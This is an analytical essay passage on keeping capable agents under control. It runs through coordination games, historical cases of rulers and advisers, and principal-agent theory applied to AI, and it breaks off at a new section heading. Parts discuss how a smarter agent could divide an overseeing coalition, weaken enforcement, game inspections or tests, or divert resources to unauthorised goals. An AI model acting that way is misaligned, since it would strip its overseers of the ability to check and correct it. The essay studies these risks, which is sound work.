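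Boehm thinks all humans lived roughly this way until about twelve thousand years ago, and that societies with hereditary chiefs became common only in the last five thousand. In a band of thirty people, everyone can see how the others react to a bully, but a subject in a kingdom of a million doesn't know whether strangers in the next valley would join a revolt.

### Five ministers and a king

The political scientist Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats restraining rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. Citizens can stop a ruler who violates their rights if they act together, but their situations differ, so unless something helps them, they find it hard to agree on when to act.

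A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that five ministers want to stop a king from seizing property, and that any three of them can do it together. A minister who acts with enough colleagues gains 2, in whatever units he uses for such things. If he acts with too few, he goes to prison, which is worth −6. If he stays at home, he gets 0. (In practice, those who stay at home often share the benefit of success, which gives each minister a further reason to let the others take the risk.) If *p* is the chance that at least two of his four colleagues act, then

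expected gain from acting = 2p − 6(1 − p) = 8p − 6

so he should act only if *p* is above 75%.

This leaves two stable outcomes, since each minister will do what he expects the others to do. Either they all act and the king has to stop, or they all stay at home and he can seize what he likes, even though they may hate him just as much.

To find *p*, suppose each colleague acts with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then

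p = 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³

| Chance that each colleague acts (q) | Chance that at least two of the four act (p) | Expected gain from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | −4.6 |
| 40% | 52% | −1.8 |
| 60% | 82% | +0.6 |
| 80% | 97% | +1.8 |

The minister will act only if he believes each colleague is at least 54% likely to act. If he thinks the likelihood is 50%, he doesn't act, even though that gives a 69% chance that enough of them would have acted. If his colleagues reason the same way, nobody acts.

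Larger models give similar results. An appendix to *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2024), a study of Islamic political thought, analyses a revolt in which each citizen joins if his own cost of revolting is below some threshold. In the limiting case it considers, either almost every member of the majority revolts or almost none does. A ruler can therefore look secure shortly before he falls, and he and his subjects may not know how close a revolt is.

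### Why the rule has to be public

Suppose the ministers have no agreed rule. One objects to a tax in March, another to a war in June and a third to an arrest in October, so the king faces one angry minister at a time. If they had all agreed beforehand that he must not tax without the council's consent, all five would have known in March that it was time to oppose him together.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment. They think this explains why law tends to be open, clear, stable and general. A rule that only judges understand is of little use to a crowd deciding whether to act. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, likewise explains political institutions as a way of choosing one of several possible stable outcomes.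 He uses Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people pick because they expect others to pick it too.

The signal to act has to be as public as the rule. Ministers who each receive a private letter don't know whether the others have opened theirs, but if a herald reads the letter to all five in one room, each sees the others hear it.

A good rule seldom needs enforcing. If a king knows that all five ministers will confront him over an illegal tax, he has no reason to levy it. Weingast argues that democracy is stable only when officials find it in their own interests to respect its limits. He applies this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament's supporters replaced one king and set terms for the next. A king may also gain from such limits. Soldiers and lenders are wary of a king who can break any promise once he has won, and they have more reason to trust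 him if a council could punish him for it.

The ministers' calculation depends on the payoffs and on what they expect of one another, not directly on the king's intelligence. But a cleverer king can do a lot to change what they expect.

### Dividing the coalition

The king's obvious response is to bribe some of the ministers. Each bribe leaves the others with fewer possible allies, so each remaining minister needs more confidence in the rest before acting.

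| Ministers the king has bought | Allies each remaining minister needs | Confidence he needs in each possible ally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 4 | 54% |
| 1 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 87% |
| 3 | not enough ministers left | none would suffice |

If the ministers think that each honest colleague is 80% likely to act, their plan still works after one bribe but fails after two. After two bribes, the three honest ministers could still stop the king, but they no longer trust each other enough to try. He may not have to pay anyone, because a convincing rumour that two ministers have taken bribes would have the same effect.

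Bandeira (2024) studies this weakness in constitutions. A constitution that limits a powerful leader relies on other people to enforce it, and the leader can sway them with bribes or threats of violence. Hobbes thought promises in general get their strength "from fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". By that reasoning, the ministers need a way to punish both the king and any colleague who takes his money.

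A ruler can also stop the members of a coalition from reaching each other. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks took Petrograd's telephone exchange, bridges and railway stations before most of their opponents had organised a response.

### Four people whom institutions held

The Athenians could banish a politician for ten years without accusing him of anything. Once a year their assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it voted yes, about two months later citizens scratched names on pieces of broken pottery and handed them in face down. If at least 6,000 people took part, the man with the most votes had ten days to leave. He kept his property and could come back after the ten years.

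This solved most of the ministers' problem. Everyone knew the date and the threshold, and a voter on the losing side risked very little. If failure carries no penalty, the expected gain in the example becomes 2p, so acting is worthwhile even when success is unlikely.

Themistocles had led Athens to victory over the Persian fleet at Salamis, and the historian Thucydides thought nobody was better at judging what to do in a sudden crisis. The Athenians voted to ostracise him in the late 470s BC. In a well near the Acropolis, archaeologists later found about 190 potsherds with his name written on them by only about 14 people, so his enemies had apparently prepared votes for others to use. He never returned, but Athens had no control over him once he left, and he ended his life governing a city for the king of Persia. Exile also fails if the exiled person comes back, as Napoleon did from Elba.

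Athenian ostracism failed when its targets cooperated. Around 416 BC, according to Plutarch, the rival leaders Nicias and Alcibiades were both at risk of being ostracized, so they told their supporters to vote together against a third man, Hyperbolus. The Athenians banished Hyperbolus and never held another ostracism.

Galileo was one of the most intelligent people of his century, and the Roman Inquisition held him for the last eight years of his life. In 1632 he published a dialogue that favoured the view that the Earth moves. The Inquisition summoned him to Rome, threatened him with torture, and in June 1633 made him renounce that view on his knees. Only seven of the ten cardinals who judged him signed the sentence, which was enough. His employer, the Grand Duke of Tuscany, would not defy the pope for him. If he had stayed in his earlier post in Padua, under the more defiant Republic of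 Venice, the pope might have found it much harder to seize him.

The Inquisition confined Galileo but could not stop printers beyond its reach from publishing his work. A Latin translation of his *Dialogue* came out in Strasbourg in 1635. In 1638 a printer in Leiden published his last major work, on motion and the strength of materials, which he had finished under house arrest.

In March 1890 Wilhelm II, who was 31, made Otto von Bismarck resign as chancellor. Bismarck had unified Germany through three short wars and headed the Prussian government for more than 27 years, and he often appears in lists of strategists whom no coalition could stop. But the constitution, which he had largely written himself, let the emperor appoint and dismiss the chancellor.

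Bismarck had tried to prevent this by invoking an order of 1852 that required ministers to consult him before they reported to the monarch. Enforcing it would have let him control much of what Wilhelm heard, but Wilhelm demanded that he withdraw it. Bismarck had also just lost his majority in parliament, so he had no other power to set against the emperor's. The dismissal lasted, and he spent his retirement attacking his successors in the newspapers. Germany also lost his skill. Within months his successors let his secret treaty with Russia lapse, which many historians regard as a serious mistake.

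One man's decision was enough to dismiss Bismarck, so no coalition had to form against him. In the terms of the example, *k* was 1. But a right to dismiss someone constrains them only if the person who holds it is prepared to use it. Wilhelm I had earlier held the same power for years. He sometimes disagreed strongly with Bismarck, but he usually gave way when Bismarck threatened to resign, because he did not think he could manage without him.

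J. Robert Oppenheimer's case shows the same thing even more clearly. In 1943 army security officers did not want to clear him for the atomic bomb project because he had communist friends and relatives. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, overruled them because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential". By 1954 the United States had the bomb and many other physicists. After a hearing that drew on much of the same history, along with his later doubts about the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one on 29 June to revoke his clearance, one day before his consulting contract expired.

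When the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, it constrained him very precisely. He could no longer see secret documents or advise officials on them, but he went on running the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and lecturing in public. He died in 1967 without getting his clearance back. The government annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

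### Four people whom they failed to hold

On 1 December 50 BC the Roman Senate voted on a proposal that Julius Caesar and his rival Pompey should both give up their armies. According to the historian Appian, it passed by 370 to 22. The consul Gaius Marcellus disliked the result, so he closed the meeting and asked Pompey to defend Rome against Caesar. The majority had publicly agreed on what they wanted, but it made no difference because none of them commanded an army.

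The following month the Senate ordered Caesar to disband his forces or become a public enemy. Instead, he crossed the Rubicon into Italy with a single legion. The order would have stopped him if his soldiers had accepted it, because he depended on their obedience. But he had led them for years, and they expected him to reward them. When his best general, Titus Labienus, went over to Pompey, the legions stayed with Caesar.

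About sixty senators stabbed Caesar to death in March 44 BC, using both of Hobbes's methods, a secret plot and a confederacy. They still did not get what they wanted. More civil wars followed, and Caesar's heir Octavian became Rome's first emperor.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is more accurately described as the defeat of the Aztecs by a huge coalition, with a few hundred Spaniards in it who came out on top afterwards. Its leader, Hernán Cortés, and Francisco Pizarro are the favourite precedents for the claim that a small party with better strategy can take over a whole civilisation. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital in June 1520 and killed hundreds of them, but a smallpox epidemic then killed a large part of the population. By the time the city fell in 1521, tens of thousands of Indigenous allies were fighting on Cortés's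 side, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

Cortés was good at dividing people. In 1520 the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had disobeyed, sent a force larger than Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés bribed some of the men with gold, captured their commander in a night attack and recruited most of the rest.

But Cortés lost to officials from Spain. In 1526 a royal judge arrived in Mexico with papers suspending him as governor, and he gave up the post. The crown later made him a marquess and sent a viceroy to rule instead. Cortés needed the king to recognise his titles and lands, and many of his fellow Spaniards would not have followed him into open rebellion. Moctezuma had far more soldiers than the judge, but he controlled nothing that Cortés needed in the same way.

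In November 1532 Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and many supporters of his defeated brother welcomed the Spaniards. Pizarro kept Atahualpa alive as a captive for eight months, during which he continued to give his armies orders. A coalition that takes its orders from one person is easy to coordinate, but anyone who seizes that person can use those orders against it. In 1536 a later emperor, Manco Inca, raised a huge army and besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards, along with their allies, in Cuzco. He failed to take the city, although an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. Followers of a rival Spaniard broke into Pizarro's house and killed him in 1541.

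The most recent case lasted five days and began on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Unusually, a non-profit board controlled the business and owed nothing to its investors, partly so that it could make such a decision. The only reason the directors gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who came with him. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive and still holds the job three years later. Only one of the four directors kept his seat on the new board.

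The employees solved the coordination problem that the board had failed to solve. An open letter shows each new signatory how many others have signed, and Microsoft's offer meant that a signatory who lost her job would have another one waiting. In the terms of the ministers' example, these raised *p* and left signatories with almost nothing to lose if the effort failed. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of shares, which the dismissal threatened. The directors had not named a specific offence to people outside the boardroom, so even those who might have agreed with them had little on which to base their support.

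| Person | What the people constraining them held | What the person depended on | Outcome | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themistocles, late 470s BC | A vote with a fixed date and threshold | Permission to live in Athens | Held | For life, but he went to serve Persia |
| Galileo, 1633 | Courts, prisons and a ban on his book | His patron's protection | Held | For life, but his books spread |
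| Bismarck, 1890 | The right to dismiss him | The emperor's confidence | Held | For life |
| Oppenheimer, 1954 | Access to secrets | That access, for his work as an adviser | Held | For life; annulled in 2022 |
| Caesar, 49 BC | Legal authority and Pompey's armies | His legions' loyalty | Failed | Until his murder five years later, which did not restore the Republic |
| Cortés, 1519–21 | Far larger forces | Indigenous allies | Failed | The conquest lasted, but the crown removed him as governor |
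| Pizarro, 1532–33 | A far larger army | Control of the emperor, and local allies | Failed | The conquest lasted, but a rival's followers killed him |
| Altman, 2023 | The legal right to dismiss him | Staff and Microsoft | Failed | He is still in office |

The outcome in most of these cases depended on what third parties did. Prussian officials kept working for Wilhelm after Bismarck left, and the commission had other physicists to consult. Caesar's soldiers and Altman's staff stayed with the man each institution was trying to remove. Wilhelm's legal authority to dismiss Bismarck in 1890 was about as clear as the OpenAI board's authority to dismiss Altman in 2023.

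One can therefore run a rough test beforehand by asking who would stop working for the institution if it dismissed this person tomorrow, and whether it could manage without them. A company that had handed most of its operations to an AI system might find that it could not manage without the system, much as Wilhelm I felt he could not manage without Bismarck. The company would still have the right to switch the system off, but doing so would seriously harm the business.

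### What limits the comparison

Eight famous cases cannot show how often institutions succeed, because the cases became famous for being dramatic, and their even split between success and failure is a result of that selection. Writers who want to warn about superintelligence tend to collect conquerors and coups, and leave out the many capable ministers who lost an argument and resigned. Boehm's quiet hunting bands suggest that the best constraints leave the least evidence, but a person clever enough to manipulate a committee unnoticed also leaves little evidence.

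"Capable" also covers advantages other than intelligence. Caesar had veteran legions, and Pizarro had horses and steel. There is no reason to think that the Aztecs and the Incas were less intelligent than the Spaniards, or that OpenAI's directors were less intelligent than Altman. Galileo is a better example, since he was surely more intelligent than most of the cardinals, but their contest was about church politics, and he was not obviously better at that than they were. For instance, at the end of his dialogue he gave the pope's favourite argument to Simplicio, a character who loses arguments throughout the book.

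The gaps in ability between people were small in any case. Hobbes began from the premise that the difference between one man and another is "not so considerable". His argument that people are equally prudent depends on their gaining experience at the same rate. AI systems that work much faster than people and pool what they learn would gain it faster.

A more intelligent opponent would probably be better at dividing a coalition. Suppose the opponent approaches each member separately, and the coalition fails if a majority change sides. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger coalition is then less likely to fail than a small one if each member has a less than 50% chance of changing sides, but more likely to fail if that chance is above 50%.

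The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments won over nearly half of the people who had disagreed with it. But changing one's mind about British policy is much easier than betraying an ally, so the result is weak evidence of how many members of a real coalition would defect. It does suggest that adding members may weaken a coalition if its opponent is sufficiently more persuasive than any human in these cases. Members who are individually hard to persuade, or a rule against private conversations with the opponent, would help more than extra members.

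Finally, each of the eight people had a single body that could be in only one place at a time, needed sleep and would die within a few decades. The Athenians could therefore send Themistocles away, and the Inquisition could confine Galileo to a villa outside Florence. Caesar's assassins failed to save the Republic, but killing him removed him permanently.

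## Delegating to someone who knows more

The Athenians could send Themistocles away because they were willing to manage without him. Someone who hires a surgeon or a fund manager wants the expert's help, and has to get good work from them without being able to judge it. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it and may want something different.

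*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the costs of delegation, following a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling. The principal spends money on monitoring the agent, and the agent spends money on reassuring her. Even then, she bears some loss because the agent's decisions still differ from those she would have made. If this loss stays small however clever the agent is, people have less to fear from delegating to a superintelligence.

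### A contract for work that nobody can watch

Suppose an orchard owner hires a plant pathologist to save a diseased crop, which is worth 100 if it survives. The crop survives with probability 0.8 if the pathologist works hard and 0.4 if he only pretends to. The time and trouble of working hard are as bad for him as losing 10. The owner can't tell which he is doing by watching him, so she can only pay him according to whether the crop survives. He has no savings, so she can't make him pay her if it dies.

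Let w be his pay if the crop survives. He gets nothing if it dies. He will work hard if

0.8w − 10 ≥ 0.4w

so w must be at least 25. (At exactly 25 he is indifferent, and economists usually assume that he then does what the principal prefers.) His expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20. Half of that covers his effort, and the other 10 is a surplus, which economists call an agency rent. The owner expects to keep 80 − 20 = 60. If she paid him nothing, he would do the minimum and she would expect 40.

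If she could watch him properly, she would pay him 10 and keep 70. So her ignorance costs her 10, but she still gets most of the benefit of his expertise without knowing any plant pathology.

A deposit would save her even that. Suppose he had some money and agreed to pay her 10 if the crop died and receive 15 if it survived. He would still be 25 better off if the crop survived, so he would work just as hard, but his expected pay would be only 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10. An AI system that owns nothing can't put down a deposit.

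The surplus depends on how much the result reveals about his effort. The table varies only the chance that the crop survives when he doesn't really try.

| Chance of survival without effort | Pay needed on success | His expected surplus | What she keeps if he works hard | What she keeps if she pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 66.7 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
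| 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

In the last row, good luck looks so much like good work that she does better to pay nothing and accept the minimum.

His intelligence affects the outcome only through the costs and the probabilities. A cleverer pathologist might save the crop with probability 0.9 when he tries and 0.4 when he doesn't. She then needs to pay him only 20 on success, and she expects to keep 72. Another might save the crop with probability 0.7 even when he barely tries, so she can pay him nothing and expect 70. She is better off with either of them than with the original pathologist.

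### Hanson and Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson thinks delegating to AI would turn out roughly this way. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described how people might gradually lose control to systems that seem to be helping them. Christiano worried that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly. An automated police force, for example, might drive down complaints while giving people a false sense of security. He also worried that some systems would seek influence for themselves, and that an automated company might eventually "just take the money and run".

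Hanson replied that economists have studied agents for decades without finding that delegation gets harder when agents are smarter, all else equal. They have found that it gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier, and when agents are difficult to replace or can easily coordinate. Most of their models already treat the agent as perfectly rational, which Hanson takes to mean infinitely smart, and the losses from delegating are still modest. He expects these losses to grow roughly in proportion to how much people get done through agents, so people who get twice as much done would lose about twice as much and still come out ahead.

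He asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run the kingdom. He writes that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average with more capable advisers, and he suspects the child does better.

Christiano answered that these models treat the principal as infinitely smart too. They can show what happens when an agent has hidden information, but not what happens when the agent reasons much better than the principal. Christiano expected that if economists modelled a principal who reasons less well than her agent, they would find much the same costs as with hidden information. This seems right, since a conclusion she can't reach is hidden from her even if she has all the evidence.

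He also imagined a neighbouring king. If the neighbour acquires much smarter advisers, the young king has to defer more and more to his own to keep up. The young king may gain from each adviser he appoints and still end up with less influence than if neither king could hire such advisers.

Hanson wasn't persuaded. He said that hidden information causes trouble mainly when it concerns the agent's ability and effort, and that there's no obvious reason smarter agents would have much more of it. He added that some models do combine a principal of limited rationality with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't predict large extra losses. When a reader asked which models he meant, he linked to a search for "principal agent".

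Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature in 2020 and consulted several economists who work on contracts. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that takes advantage of its customers' mistakes. So although economists haven't found that smarter agents cause bigger losses, they have hardly studied the question.

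Carlier and Davidson also think Hanson misread Christiano's story, which doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and then use them to cause a disaster. Similarly, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the harm to him is far greater than any agency rent he paid. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalled that Christiano had denied making a claim about agency and said he was worried about the redistribution of wealth. This baffled Hanson, who had thought agency was the whole point. Hanson and Christiano agree that rents would make AI systems rich, because without them the systems' owners would keep everything the systems earned.

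### What the principal has to know

The orchard owner's contract works because she knows everything the pathologist might do. Suppose he can also do something she hasn't thought of, such as spraying dying trees with a dye that makes them pass inspection. The dye costs him 2 and he collects 25 for certain, so he gains 23, whereas honest work would gain him only 10. She pays 25 for a crop worth nothing. If the dye also poisons the soil, she loses the orchard as well, and the contract doesn't limit her loss.

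Stuart Russell imagines a much larger accident of the same kind. People ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it invents a catalyst that does this quickly. The reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

The modest losses that Hanson cites come from standard models, which leave out such accidents and so rule out large losses. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents a model in which every outcome is worth zero or more to the principal, so the worst an agent can do is produce nothing of value. The principal also knows the cost of each action and the chance that it leads to each outcome. Other well-known models of delegation assume that she knows how far the agent's interests differ from hers, an assumption that *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing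 Misalignment* (2025) calls unrealistic for AI.

Economists could add to their models a catastrophic action that the principal hasn't thought of, but Carlier and Davidson doubt that they would learn much, because the agent will take the action if it gains from it. Hanson objected that the supply and demand model is useful even though its conclusions also follow quickly from its assumptions. That is fair, but the two sides disagree about which actions a superintelligence could take, and contract theorists can't answer that question.

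A principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions can partly protect herself by paying him a fixed share of the output. The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that this gives her the best guarantee against the actions she doesn't know about. The orchard owner already does this, because 25 is a quarter of 100. The pathologist can always gain 10 by working hard, so he will choose something else only if it gains him at least 10. Since he gets a quarter of the output, the output must be worth at least 40 on average, and she keeps at least 30. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the general result. If the agent's share is α, each unit he gains brings her at least (1 − α)/α, which is 3 in this case.

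This guarantee holds even though the principal does not know what her agent will do. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) suggests using such contracts to hire specialists who know more than the principal. But she must know at least one useful thing the agent could do. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) points out that no guarantee is possible if she knows nothing about his actions.

The guarantee can also greatly reduce what the principal earns. Dütting and colleagues report that when an agent has n possible actions, the best contract of this kind may earn her as little as 1/n of what the ideal contract would. A more intelligent agent would presumably have more actions to choose from, so the gap between her earnings and what a fully informed principal could earn might keep growing, though she would still gain from hiring him.

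A more serious limitation is that she has to see the real output. Carroll's contract protects her from the dye if she pays a quarter of what the fruit fetches at market, but not if she pays when the trees pass inspection. So a principal who knows less than her agent should pay for what she actually wants, and only after she has it.

Someone who delegates to an expert can't always find out whether the advice was good. Christiano contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether electing her would create the kind of society he wants. A machine can practise persuading Bob by trial and error, but Bob may never find out whether its advice about the kind of society Alice would create was good.

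### Who enforces the contract?

The owner also needs some way to stop the pathologist from picking the fruit and selling it himself. Suppose a court catches such thefts with probability e and takes back whatever he stole, leaving him with nothing. If the crop is worth V, he hands it over only if

w ≥ (1 − e)V

When e is 90% and V is 100, pay of 10 would keep him honest, and he already gets 25. If the crop is worth 1,000, she has to pay him 100. The pay needed to keep him honest then rises in proportion to the stakes, much as Hanson expects.

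But this holds only while e stays the same. If a cleverer pathologist can reduce the court's chance of catching him to 50%, she has to pay him 500 to hand over a crop worth 1,000. If the court can't catch him at all, he has no reason to hand over anything.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, focused on enforcement in his reply to Hanson. He argued that economists mostly study agents in places where institutions punish the worst behaviour, and that politics provides examples where such punishment is missing. Edward V of England was twelve, the same age as Hanson's imaginary monarch, when his uncle and protector Richard took the throne from him in 1483. Richard probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong 36 days into his reign. Armstrong also mentions the Guangxu Emperor of China, but he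 was in his twenties when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

These cases are striking, but they are also selected. Henry III of England was surely better off with William Marshal as his regent than he would have been with a fool. Henry became king at nine, during a civil war, when a French prince held London. Marshal, who was about seventy and one of the most accomplished soldiers in Europe, defeated the invaders and governed for the boy until shortly before his own death.

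Ministers and generals have also deposed many adult rulers. One reply to Armstrong pointed out that the useful comparison is between the rates at which advisers depose child and adult rulers, though nobody in the exchange counted cases. If the rate is no higher for children, a wider gap in understanding may not make betrayal more likely.

The difference between Richard and Marshal had little to do with intelligence. Richard had a plausible claim to the crown and enough armed men to take it, and a twelve-year-old could not have enforced any agreement against him. As with Bismarck and Altman, the outcome depended on whom other people would obey. A very capable adviser who controls the soldiers can break his bargain, so the child has to rely on the adviser's character.

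Hanson's claim is also about averages. A child king might expect cleverer regents to make his kingdom richer on average and still have good reason to refuse them if even a few would kill him.

Carlier and Davidson think contracts with AI systems should be enforceable while the systems are about as smart as people, or if powerful AI systems help enforce them. They add that people who found they couldn't enforce such contracts would stop using AI. But people can stop only if they notice the breaches while they can still manage without the system.

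### What a machine would want to be paid

An AI system has no living expenses, so the pathologist's 25 might mean nothing to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that incentive pay, the usual remedy for managers whose interests differ from their employers', doesn't work on an artificial agent. In its example, a system told to resolve customers' complaints quickly closes them without resolving them. The system has done what its owner asked for, and a bonus wouldn't have helped.

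Dütting and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest paying for an AI marketing agent according to the profit or attention it brings in, instead of by subscription or amount of text, as companies do now. But the money would go to the company that supplies the agent. A good contract could give that company a reason to build a better system, but the company would then face its own principal-agent problem with that system.

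Carlier and Davidson think that computing power could replace a wage if the system wanted it for its own purposes. Others compare the contract to training, in which developers shape what the system is motivated to do. A system with the right motives wouldn't need a court to enforce them. But developers can't write those motives down as exactly as a lawyer writes a clause.

The common law of agency also addresses this problem. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses it alongside the economic theory and considers both robust frameworks for dealing with many of the challenges. Under the common law, a principal can sue an agent who puts his own interests before hers, but if the agent were a machine with no money, she would have to sue someone else.

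Economists have begun to build the kind of model that Carlier and Davidson asked for. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, imagines firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents and can't enforce how the agents use it. An agent with capacity A diverts some amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem behind them. It chooses b to maximise

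m × profit(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

where m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, and ψ and b₀ determine how rewarding the unauthorised task is. The agent diverts capacity until the profit it gives up by diverting a little more is worth as much to it as the extra reward.

Prices restrain the agents to some extent. When the agents divert more of their work, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which makes diverting it less attractive.

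But Pinter also assumes that diversion makes a shared disaster more likely, and that the disaster would destroy profits without affecting the agents' reward from the unauthorised task. As the risk rises, m falls, and diversion becomes relatively more attractive. An economy can therefore settle into either a little diversion or a lot.

When every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets some of the benefit. Pinter finds that people can gain if firms jointly move some of their spending from AI capacity to verification.

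To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied relatively little diversion "for now". He calls this exercise exploratory, which is sensible because the models were estimating how much systems like themselves would cheat.

The market restrains Pinter's agents only because they care about profit. If an agent cared only about the unauthorised task, it would divert all of its capacity to it, whatever happened to wages. Unlike most people who use AI systems, the owner in the model also knows what her agent wants.

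### When the overseers cannot follow

A principal who can't write a complete contract can still keep the right to question and replace her agent, as legislatures do with central banks. Rost argues that such arrangements assume that those who govern and those they govern think in roughly comparable ways, an assumption political theorists have never had to state.

Rost tests an imagined superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Lower levels of government keep every power they haven't delegated, and humans can suspend or dissolve the machine's role and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the machine is trying to do its job. The table gives the six tests and their results.

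| Test | What it asks | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow the reasons for its decisions and judge whether they are acceptable? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Can citizens contest its decisions and prevent arbitrary interference? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it keep to tasks that lower levels of government can't do? | Fails, but better design might repair it |
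| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone punish it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

Subsidiarity fails because a machine that does its job very well keeps getting more jobs. A legislature impressed by its flood management might give it the water supply, and later farming. Every vote would be democratic, but the legislature would eventually have little left to decide. A crisis could have the same effect faster, because people tend to forgive an official who exceeds his powers and saves them. Rost thinks independent reviewers who enforce clear limits might prevent this. The proposed repair for resilience is to have several systems check one another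 so that the government doesn't depend on one.

Better design doesn't help with the other two failures. In Rost's sense, an institution dominates people if it can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if it never does. Citizens normally deal with this by changing the institution's powers or its staff. New staff won't remove the danger if it comes from the gap in ability itself.

An institution is accountable if it is open about what it does, it answers questions, and someone can punish it. In a central bank, one of these can fail without the others. A bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its governor still has to testify to the legislature, and politicians can decline to reappoint her. Rost expects all three to weaken together with a superintelligence, because overseers who couldn't follow its published reasoning also couldn't judge its answers or know when to punish it. Citizens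 couldn't endorse or contest its decisions either, so legitimacy and non-domination would suffer too.

Central banks show that an overseer can sometimes manage with much less understanding than the agent. Few legislators could run a central bank's economic models, but anyone can compare inflation with the target. In Britain and the United States, a separate agency compiles the inflation figures, so the legislature can judge the bank by a result that the bank doesn't report itself.

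Even then, it can be hard to know whom to blame. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, when the Bank of England's target was 2%. Anyone could see that the Bank had missed its target, but it took economists about as well trained as the Bank's own to work out how much was the Bank's fault and how much was due to energy prices. Rost adds that a superintelligence might anticipate and influence the figures people would judge it by.

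Courts deal with expertise differently. Most people can't tell whether a judge has applied the law correctly, so they leave that to an appeal court, whose members have the same training. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, as Rost says, but a diligent reader can get through it. The public needs only some trustworthy people who can follow the judge's reasoning.

A court can be unable to do this even with a simple machine. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Rost distinguishes this kind of opacity from incomprehensibility. The judges could have understood COMPAS if the company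 had shown them how it worked, but disclosure would not help if no human could understand the reasoning.

Rost considers the objection that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to reject a superintelligence. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the framework doesn't reject everything. That is true, but Rost also counts a gap as radical only when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for these checks to work, so a radical gap is certain to weaken the checks by definition. It is still uncertain whether a given superintelligence doing a given job would put its overseers in that position. It might well if its job were to decide what a fair society looks like, but probably wouldn't if its job were to keep a reservoir's water level between two marks on a wall.

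## What mathematics says about weak checkers

Someone who can't run a reservoir can still see whether the water is between the two marks, and some very hard intellectual work is almost as easy to check. In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the same map can check that length by adding up the distances, and the result doesn't depend on Helsgaun's skill or luck.

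Proving that no shorter trip existed was much harder. It took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. A route proves that a trip of its length exists, but the claim that no trip is shorter applies to every other route. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers come with evidence that a checker can verify quickly. When the answer is no, there may be no short evidence to check.

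In the 1980s computer scientists found that a checker can get much further if she is allowed to ask questions.

### A secret coin

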